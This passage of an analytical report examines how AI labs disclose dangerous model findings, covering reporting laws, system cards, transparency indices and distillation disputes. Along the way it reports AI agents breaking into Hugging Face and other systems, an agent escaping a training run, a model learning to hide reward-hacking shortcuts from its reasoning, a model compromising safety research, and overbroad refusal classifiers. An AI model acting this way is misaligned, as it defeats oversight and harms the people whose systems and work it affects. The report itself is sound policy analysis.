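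The warnings explain only part of the legal exposure. The groups also sued Meta, which has built much less of its public image on such warnings than Anthropic has. If the groups would have sued anyway, keeping quiet would only have left them with fewer useful quotations.

Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By their count, more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November.

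The signatories objected that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its words. The mismatch had been easy to see in June, when OpenAI and Anthropic published warnings, launched their most powerful models and filed to sell shares within the same fortnight (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). A lab can fix the mismatch by slowing down or by warning less, and warning less is easier. Campaigns against hypocrisy could therefore discourage disclosure, even though the campaigners want more of it.

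### Safeguards that get in customers' way

A lab that declares a model dangerous has to do something about it. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to look for jailbreaks, a policy it said "carries real costs for us with customers". Users complained that the safeguards were too broad, and the classifier added after the export control made them broader.

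These burdens connect disclosure to open-weight competition more directly than the lawsuit or the inquiries do. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to the developer or accept the developer's classifiers. When OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face was already investigating the attack with open-source models it ran itself. A security team that can't tolerate interruptions might choose a weaker model for the same reason, even at the same price.

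On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, because the model had reached the "critical" threshold. It warned customers that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work. The same day, Anthropic advertised that its new Fable and Mythos models had 85% fewer interruptions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity. It also introduced a way to monitor large customers' use without storing their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

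Anthropic was answering complaints about cost, data and refusals, all of which make a cheaper model that customers can run themselves more attractive. But OpenAI became more cautious while facing the same open-weight competitors, so competition from them can't alone explain what Anthropic did. OpenAI was recovering from the Hugging Face incident, while Anthropic was recovering from months of refusals and was closer to selling shares. A better classifier can also let through more harmless requests without letting through more attacks, so fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean less protection.

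### What the law requires

Three laws set a minimum for what the leading labs must report. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place their main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the EU requirements.

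| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk | Broadly as in California | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the safety framework and model report where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| What only officials get | Incident reports; summaries of risks from models in internal use | Broadly as in California | The full framework and model report; serious-incident reports |
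| Main deadlines | Public report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; internal-use summaries every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Incidents within 72 hours | Model report normally by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
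| Internal models | Covered in part, mostly through reports to officials | Broadly as in California | Disputed because of the research exemption |
| Open-weight developers | Covered above the same thresholds | Covered above the same thresholds | Covered if the model poses a systemic risk |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |

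None of these laws requires a lab to tell the public about a dangerous capability as soon as it finds one. In California, the duty to publish begins when the lab releases the model. If the lab uses the model only internally, officials may receive a summary of the risk while the public hears nothing. The lab can also leave trade secrets and details that would endanger security out of the public report, if it describes and justifies what it has removed.

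SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, which the break-in at Hugging Face did not. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception, so that exclusion might not apply, but lawyers could still argue about whether the agents' behaviour was deceptive and how much risk it revealed.

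If California's reporting duty had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services confidentially. It went public two days after its security alert. But if discovery meant the first observations in late May, the deadline would have passed in mid-June, a month before the break-in. The law gives labs an incentive to date "discovery" from when senior managers understand what their staff have seen.

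The code of practice sets a shorter deadline of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the uncertainty about internal models remains. In its document for complying with the Californian and European rules, OpenAI applies its risk assessments to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from models evading oversight. OpenAI says its broader Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law.

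Open-weight developers get no general exemption, so Amazon's Ergo is treated no more leniently than a closed model of the same size. But a start-up with revenue below $500 million avoids California's safety framework, risk summaries and fines, however capable its model is. And once other companies run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer may never learn of an incident that it would otherwise have to report. California's rules therefore fall hardest on large closed labs, which exceed the revenue threshold and can see how customers use their models.

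### How a duty to report changes the calculation

In the earlier break-even example, the lab with a 3-month lead was $40 million better off if it stayed silent. A legal duty to report reduces that advantage by the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. California's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation would not change the lab's decision even if the state were certain to catch it.

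The maximum European fine could outweigh the advantage of silence. At 3% of yearly sales, it would be about $2 billion for a lab with yearly sales of four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. A 2% chance of that fine would cancel the $40 million advantage of silence. Disclosing a loss-of-control finding brings in no extra sales, so silence saves the full $100 million cost of disclosure, and the chance of the fine would have to be 5% to offset it. These assumptions favor deterrence, because regulators seldom impose the maximum and the Commission has yet to fine any lab under these rules.

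A weaker threat of punishment is enough to make a lab report confidentially, because the lab loses less when customers and rivals do not see the report. The public then depends on officials to pass on what they learn. California's emergency office must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027, which may show how common incidents are but not which lab's model was involved.

A duty to report findings also makes it riskier to look for them, as Polinsky and Shavell showed for hazardous products. Suppose, as before, that a test has a one in five chance of revealing a dangerous capability. If the lab can hide the result, the most it can lose is the cost of the test. If it must publish a result that will lose it $40 million, the test's expected cost rises by $8 million. For a loss-of-control finding, it rises by $20 million. The Commission now wants Anthropic to explain three break-ins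 that Anthropic found only by searching its own records. A lab that never searched would have had the same break-ins but no findings to explain.

The law may also encourage labs to write vague safety frameworks. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but leaves the developer to decide most of what the framework promises. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to stop a release above a named test score. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to assess what twelve companies' frameworks commit them to. In February 2026, a month after the Californian law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The timing is consistent with the law encouraging vagueness, but ordinary competition could also explain the change, and no public evidence shows that the law was the reason.

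Regulators can limit both problems. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, so ignorance is not a complete defence, and government institutes can run their own tests. Requiring every lab to publish its incidents also makes each report less damaging, because customers have less reason to think the lab they read about is unusually careless. If that reduced the cost of disclosure in the example from $100 million to $60 million, the lab with the 3-month lead would break even without any fine. But this only works if the cheap models that customers might switch to are covered too, and their developers may be too small for the Californian duties or unable to see what happens to their models after release.

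## The record of system cards: what was published, when, and what was left out

A lab's system cards show what it chose to publish about each model and when, so we can use them to test the three hypotheses across many releases. Under the suppression hypothesis, cards should become shorter, later or rarer as open-weight models improve. Under the selection hypothesis, they should describe models' skills more precisely than their misbehaviour.

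### Longer cards and uneven delays

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) credits the card with helping to establish the format. In it, OpenAI gave vivid examples of what could go wrong and admitted that its safeguards were limited and sometimes brittle. Later cards added thresholds (the levels of ability at which a lab says it will strengthen its safeguards) and test results showing how close a model had come to them.

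| Model | Company | Released | Card | Days from release to card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 60 pages | 0 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | About 30 pages | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 6 pages of test results | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 6 pages, later 17 | 22 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 5 April 2025 | About 14 pages | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
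| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | About 31 pages, shared with o4-mini | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | About 120 pages, shared with Sonnet 4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | Under 10 pages | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | Short card and a separate safety report | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | 244 pages | 0 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | Long report with appendices | Out by early June |
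| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 319 pages, shared with Mythos 5 | 0 |

Anthropic's system cards have grown the most. Willison (2025) noted in *System Card* that the Claude 4 card was nearly three times as long as the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier. *Anthropic's large language models* (systems-analysis.ru) lists a card for each of the 21 Claude models released between March 2024 and June 2026. Open-weight models became much stronger and cheaper over the same period, so the simplest version of the suppression hypothesis, that such competition makes labs publish less, fails for Anthropic.

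The longest delay in the table was in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May and its system card in August, although outside testers had worked with versions of the model for several months before the release, according to OpenAI's answers in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Late cards are therefore not unique to the period of cheap open-weight models.

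System cards from mid-2025 are the easiest to compare by topic because the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, counted their pages for *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It found that Anthropic gave 36 pages of the Claude 4 card to severe risks such as biological weapons and 29 to whether the models deceived people, hid goals or sabotaged work. OpenAI gave severe risks 16 pages in the o3 card and left deception to an outside evaluator, Apollo Research. Google tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could evade oversight, but not how inclined it was to try. Meta gave Llama 4's severe risks about one page, with no figures, and wrote nothing on deception. xAI had published no card for Grok 3.

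Google's and Meta's cards seem to reflect selective disclosure or a lack of interest in testing for misbehaviour, but Anthropic's do not. Its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 147 pages, of which 65 assess misbehaviour, including whether the model conceals its goals, and 14 cover tests of hacking skill. Anthropic may benefit from this openness because it presents itself as the careful lab, but a reputation for care helps it mainly against OpenAI and Google. Customers who choose by price have little use for such a long assessment of misbehaviour.

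Labs also differ in how much outside testing they allow. In a survey for Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. Google devoted half a page of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card to outside testing and for months would not confirm whether the British institute had taken part.

### The 2025 cases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published nothing about its safety. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page card "meager", Fortune reported. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller report once the model left preview. It published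 a longer report in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google in an open letter of breaking a promise it made at a 2024 summit to report its models' capabilities and risks. Google replied that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the British institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But Google had advertised the model's strengths and let the public use it for three weeks before documenting its risks, and calling the release a preview did not make the model harder to misuse. Publishing the strengths first is consistent with selective disclosure, but the revised card included detailed results on hacking, so Google had not meant to keep those results secret.

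OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI had stronger models on sale, which supports the argument, although GPT-4.1 beat some of the company's existing models at programming. A month later, OpenAI opened a web page of safety results that included GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. The page covered everyday problems such as harmful content and invented facts, and OpenAI called it a snapshot.

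GPT-4.1 is the case that best fits an explanation based on competition from open-weight models. It came with two smaller versions, mini and nano, which OpenAI sold cheaply to developers who might otherwise have used an open model. By mid-2026 neither had its own system card, according to Ask Sage's *Canonical Provider Documentation*. Thin margins on cheap models would explain that, but the same inventory shows that the small GPT-5 models share the large model's card, so OpenAI did not routinely leave out its cheapest models.

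xAI had the longest delay of 2025 between releasing a model and publishing its system card. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published the card on 20 August, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the company. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied in July that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had results at launch but sold the model for six weeks without publishing them. The critics worked for rivals with closed models, so competition can also expose a lab that discloses too little.

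In a Financial Times report that April, people who had tested OpenAI's models said they now got "just a few days" for evaluations that had once taken weeks or months, as quoted in EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. They blamed the race to release models ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts can be true, because automation speeds up tests that a lab already knows how to run but does little for an expert who needs time to think of a new way to make a model misbehave.

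According to the other report, Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, holding generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months. Staff said managers had blocked work that might help competitors or make Gemini look bad. Google DeepMind replied that it had updated its policies but remained committed to publishing and put out hundreds of papers a year. This is the clearest example of proprietary cost in the record, because the reported purpose was to stop others from using the research. A rule that delays papers on training methods does not necessarily delay warnings, though it would delay a paper that contained both.

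All five cases fell within six months of DeepSeek's release of R1, so pressure from open-weight models could have contributed to them. None of the companies gave that as a reason, though, and accounts from inside OpenAI and Google describe a race among the developers of the best models. Price pressure should have affected cheap models most, but GPT-4.1 was the only cheap model among these cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were their makers' flagships.

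### The same companies in 2026

Most of these companies published more in 2026. Google had already released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a card stating that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels. A separate report described the tests behind that statement. Samadi considers the two documents together more serious than the card alone, but warns that the short card is the one most readers see.

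OpenAI no longer uses the excuse it gave for GPT-4.1, that a model is too ordinary to need a system card. Its *Deployment safety* page lists cards or addenda even for intermediate versions such as GPT-6.1 Terra and the October updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna. But an addendum can be thin, like the one for GPT-5.1 in 2025, which reported what OpenAI called "updated baseline safety metrics" rather than a new assessment of every danger.

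Meta changed the most. It published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework, though Özcan and colleagues point out that the framework did not commit it to publishing one. For Muse Spark, which it offered through its own Meta AI service, Meta reported that the model probably had high-risk abilities in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and explained why it judged the remaining risk acceptable once they were in place. It could make that argument because it ran the model itself and controlled the safeguards. Meta may therefore have disclosed more partly because it retreated from open weights, though new managers and new laws arrived at about the same time.

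xAI's documentation still lagged. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. For risk assessment, they gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. xAI also failed for the first time to return the institute's survey. The grades are judgements by people who want stricter standards, and the institute had to assume that the companies' statements were true.

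Even the leading labs had developed a gap in their testing. In 2025 Anthropic reported a trial of how much Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. A year later the institute assessed several companies' flagship models and found that no company had run a controlled trial of this kind on them. Such trials are slow and expensive, so thin margins may have led labs to cut them as optional. The reason may also be innocent, since another trial is unlikely to change what a lab does once it applies its strong safeguards to every new model.

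The institute also criticised the timing and independence of outside tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. The July break-in at Hugging Face, a few weeks later, showed why the period before release matters. OpenAI and Google paid some of their testers, and the reviewers found almost no independent checks of the labs' own evaluations.

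Important results can also be hard to notice in longer cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It highlights a test by the British AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to evaluate it. Anthropic included the result but placed it beneath a reassuring headline. Simula considered this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than its evidence showed.

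Simula found two more omissions. Anthropic had stopped giving some details about test questions that leaked into its training data, and it had added a safeguard that made the model perform worse on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. Anthropic later revised the card to describe a safeguard that redirects requests about building advanced language models to an Opus model. If this was the same safeguard, Anthropic had at first secretly weakened its product for people who might have been building a competing one.

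These findings support a mild form of selection, in which a lab publishes an embarrassing result but does not draw attention to it. They do not support the idea that cheap models cause this selection. Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about leaked test questions and how its models compared with competitors'.

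### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures openness more broadly. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored thirteen developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company disclosed its risk evaluations when it released a model. Thirty-four questions covered what went into the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Seven companies submitted reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled the evidence with help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand.

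The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain nothing from a very high one. In terms of the unravelling argument, this would mean that buyers stop penalising a company for withholding information once it has disclosed enough to avoid a very low rank.

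| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Companies cut back disclosure less than the fall in the average score suggests. The researchers rewrote the questions for 2025, made several harder, and added low-scoring companies such as xAI. Every company filed its own report in 2024, but some companies, including Anthropic, did not in 2025. Some of the decline is real, because companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

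The largest falls in transparency scores were at Mistral and Meta, both of which had built their names on open-weight models. If cheap open-weight models were making closed labs secretive, the largest falls should have been at closed labs. Posting weights also doesn't make a company open in other ways. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the overall mean.

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) better supports the view that developers disclose selectively. Developers met 62% of its criteria on what their models could do, but only 24% of those on risks and 26% of those on safeguards. OpenAI scored 100% on capabilities and 57% on risks. By 2025 companies commonly published risk evaluations as well, but rarely in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped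 with its tests, which buyers would need to know to trust the scores.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Labs have also changed their rules for responding to dangerous findings. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the day before it released o3. The new version allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in an area of risk if another leading developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

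The clause refers to any frontier developer and does not name open-weight models, but those models could trigger it most easily. Users can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, so almost any safeguard OpenAI keeps on a closed model offers stronger lasting protection. That makes the last condition easy to meet. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, so a release like it could trigger the clause.

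Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if a model's dangers exceeded its safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while rivals pressed ahead. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google and Meta also weakened or dropped their pledges. One of the institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

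The institute describes Anthropic's condition as covering competitors in general, without singling out open-weight developers. A company worried only about OpenAI or Google would also have wanted such a clause. The calls for a possible pause that Anthropic and OpenAI made in June 2026 are the closest any lab has come to including open-weight developers. Both would require companies in the United States and China to stop together, and China's leading labs mostly publish their weights.

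These clauses cover safeguards, not publication, but they may make disclosure more likely. If a lab must halt when it announces a dangerous capability, it loses months of sales. Without that obligation, the cost of disclosure in the break-even model falls and more findings become worth publicising. Anthropic published its 244-page card for Mythos Preview six weeks after changing its policy, and it was the first card under the new rules, according to the online guide *Overview*. Anthropic might have published the same card under the old policy, so the timing doesn't prove that the change led to the disclosure, but it does show that a lab can weaken a safety commitment and still publish a fuller disclosure.

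### Disclosures with little sales value

Selection least easily explains embarrassing findings that a lab publishes voluntarily. Google published one on 13 October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Developers train models partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. In one training run, Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied that penalty to its written reasoning, the notes it makes while working towards an answer. The model learned to mention shortcuts less often. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

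Anyone who saw only the first figure would have thought the training had succeeded. Google used the episode to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning, since doing so can destroy the evidence that lets people catch misbehaviour. This disclosure seems unlikely to help sell a model, because Google admitted a mistake, described a model that became harder to supervise, and gave competitors a free lesson. Google did benefit from presenting the mistake as proof that its policy was sound, and the same post reported that Gemini 4 Argon had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to. But Google could have defended the policy without publishing the figures.

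Anthropic has made smaller admissions of the same kind. It reported "some regressions" in the opening pages of the Fable 5 card, in the model's responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It said that new instructions in its own app had largely dealt with the problem, but those instructions would not help businesses that built services directly on the model. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that the summer's incidents had made it less certain of one of its risk judgements, just before it described the strongest hacking skills of any model it had released.

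Such admissions show that labs do not suppress every finding that lacks commercial value. They are weaker evidence that labs disclose their worst findings, because a lab risks little by admitting a training error it has already corrected, and doing so makes its other statements more believable.

### Do disclosures follow open-weight releases?

If the publicising hypothesis is right, alarming disclosures should cluster around major open-weight releases, while under the suppression hypothesis they should be less common at those times. The count below is this report's own calculation, not a published finding, and other reasonable counting rules would change it.

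A release counts as major if Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot or Zhipu posted the weights of a new generation of model, marked by a new name or whole-number version. An intermediate version counts only if a government institute found it comparable to a model that a closed lab had restricted. OpenAI's own open-weight models do not count, because the test concerns outside pressure. Eight releases qualify: DeepSeek R1 (20 January 2025), Llama 4 (5 April 2025), Kimi K2 (11 July 2025), GLM-5 (11 February 2026), DeepSeek V4-Pro (24 April 2026), Kimi K3 (27 July 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November 2026) and Amazon's Ergo (1 December 2026).

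A disclosure counts as alarming if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google announced that a model had reached, or might have reached, a new danger threshold, or that it was too risky for general release. It also counts if one of them announced that someone had used a model to carry out most of a serious attack, or that a model had misbehaved in a real incident or during training. Only the first report of each finding counts.

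| Date | Disclosure | Nearest major open-weight release | Within 14 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic cannot rule out that Opus 4 would help people make weapons of mass destruction | Llama 4, 47 days earlier | No |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as a high biological risk | Kimi K2, 6 days earlier | Yes |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic reports that spies used Claude to run most of a hacking campaign | GLM-5, 90 days later | No |
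| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk | GLM-5, 6 days later | Yes |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 17 days later | No |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI says its agents broke into Hugging Face | Kimi K3, 6 days later | Yes |
| Late July 2026 | Anthropic reports three break-ins by Claude models | Kimi K3, within days | Yes |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI slows development because of critical hacking skills | Kimi K3, 22 days earlier | No |
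| 25 September 2026 | OpenAI reports misbehaviour on government websites | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 40 days later | No |
| By 26 September 2026 | OpenAI reports that an agent escaped from a training run | Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 40 days later | No |
| 13 October 2026 | Google reports that a training penalty hid shortcuts | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 22 days later | No |

Four of the eleven disclosures came within 14 days before or after a release. The windows around the eight releases cover 31% of the days from January 2025 to early December 2026, so about 3.4 disclosures would fall inside them by chance. Randomly scattered dates would put four or more inside almost half the time, so the count doesn't show that disclosures clustered around releases or avoided them. At the usual 5% threshold, at least seven would have been needed to suggest clustering.

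A larger sample would not help much, because open-weight releases are so frequent. If a looser rule produced twelve releases with non-overlapping 28-day windows, the windows would cover 336 of the 730 days in two years, or 46%. Of 15 disclosures, 6.9 would be expected to fall inside them by chance, and at least 11 would have to do so for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Open-weight releases could therefore influence several announcements without the test detecting it.

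The result is also easy to manipulate. DeepSeek updated R1 six days after Anthropic released Opus 4, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking a week before Anthropic reported the hacking campaign. Counting those two models would raise the total from four to six. Six would still be too few to show a pattern, because the extra windows would also raise the number expected by chance. But a researcher who picked releases after seeing the disclosures could keep adding models until a pattern appeared. The choice of date also matters, because Moonshot announced Kimi K3 ten days before it posted the weights, and a rival might have reacted to either event.

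Most of the disclosures have a more obvious cause than an open-weight release. OpenAI published its ratings for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex when it launched those products. It disclosed the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face did, and that disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. The two July reports are therefore not independent, although the calculation treats them as if they were. Security conferences every August and December, legal deadlines and rival launches can also lead companies to make announcements around the same time. *Frontier Lag* (2026) records that DeepSeek released V4-Pro and OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to developers on the same day, 24 April 2026. A warning from Anthropic that week could have been a response to either company or to neither.

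## Warnings about open-weight rivals

A closed lab can profit from publicising a danger even if no customer reads the warning. If officials restrict powerful open-weight models as too risky, customers who would have chosen a cheap model may have to buy an expensive one. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning officials in Washington about open-weight models while preparing to sell shares.

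### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can gain by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs rise too. Suppose a closed lab charges $10 for a routine job that costs it $6, while companies hosting an open-weight model charge $5. A new testing rule then adds $1 to the lab's cost per job and $3 to the hosts'. If the hosts raise their price to $8, the lab may be able to charge $12 without losing customers. Its profit per job would then rise from $4 to $5.

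A lab advertising a dangerous skill wants customers to think that open-weight models are weak, but to alarm officials about those models, it has to present them as powerful. Unlike an advertisement, a restriction on open-weight models helps every closed lab, so even bitter competitors have a reason to lobby for it together.

### The distillation accusations

Within eight weeks of the release of R1, DeepSeek's cheap open-weight model, OpenAI warned the US government about it. In a letter dated 13 March 2025, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs wrote that China's government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and that those models were more willing to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud (Lehane, 2025). He suggested that data centres in allied countries might have to ban Chinese models that violate privacy and create security risks. But he called R1 "at best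 on par with several US models" and said the US needed both open and closed AI.

A lab that accuses a competitor of distillation can describe that competitor as both threatening and inferior, since a copy can be powerful without being as good as the original. OpenAI began raising the subject privately soon after R1 appeared. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used other companies' routing services to hide their origin, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News.

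Anthropic followed on 23 February with the much more detailed *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produced ready-made training material.

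Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other technical records. In Moonshot's case, details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way and saw it redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Anthropic's post did not include the underlying records, so outsiders had to trust its attribution. According to Anthropic's figures, DeepSeek, which was better known in Washington than the other two companies, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges.

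Anthropic said less to support its claim that this copying was dangerous. It argued that distilled models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that releasing their weights would spread dangerous abilities further. That is plausible, but the post included no safety tests of the three companies' models. Anthropic concluded that the attacks "reinforce the rationale for export controls" on advanced chips, because copying on this scale requires such chips. It also argued that, because of the copying, Chinese progress was wrongly seen as evidence that the controls had failed. Anthropic supports the controls, so this argument favors its own position.

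OpenAI's memo came shortly before an expected wave of Chinese releases. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) noted that DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major model and that other Chinese companies had launches planned for the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February. Anthropic published its accusations six days after the holiday. OpenAI may have timed its memo to discredit new competitors, or it may have complained once it found what it believed was copying.

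The government soon took up the accusations. In a memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, Associated Press). According to Fudan University in Shanghai, both houses of Congress were working on legislation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were coordinating their response through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

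### July 2026

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in mid-July turned this into a public dispute. On 19 July, David Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The next day, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had considered several restrictions on Chinese models in 2025 and dropped them all. An anonymous source close to the administration said that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies proposed a way to ban open-source models. Because the source included "or their allies", it is impossible to tell which lab asked for what.

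On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson, however, said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework to evaluate models quickly. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that an OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology.

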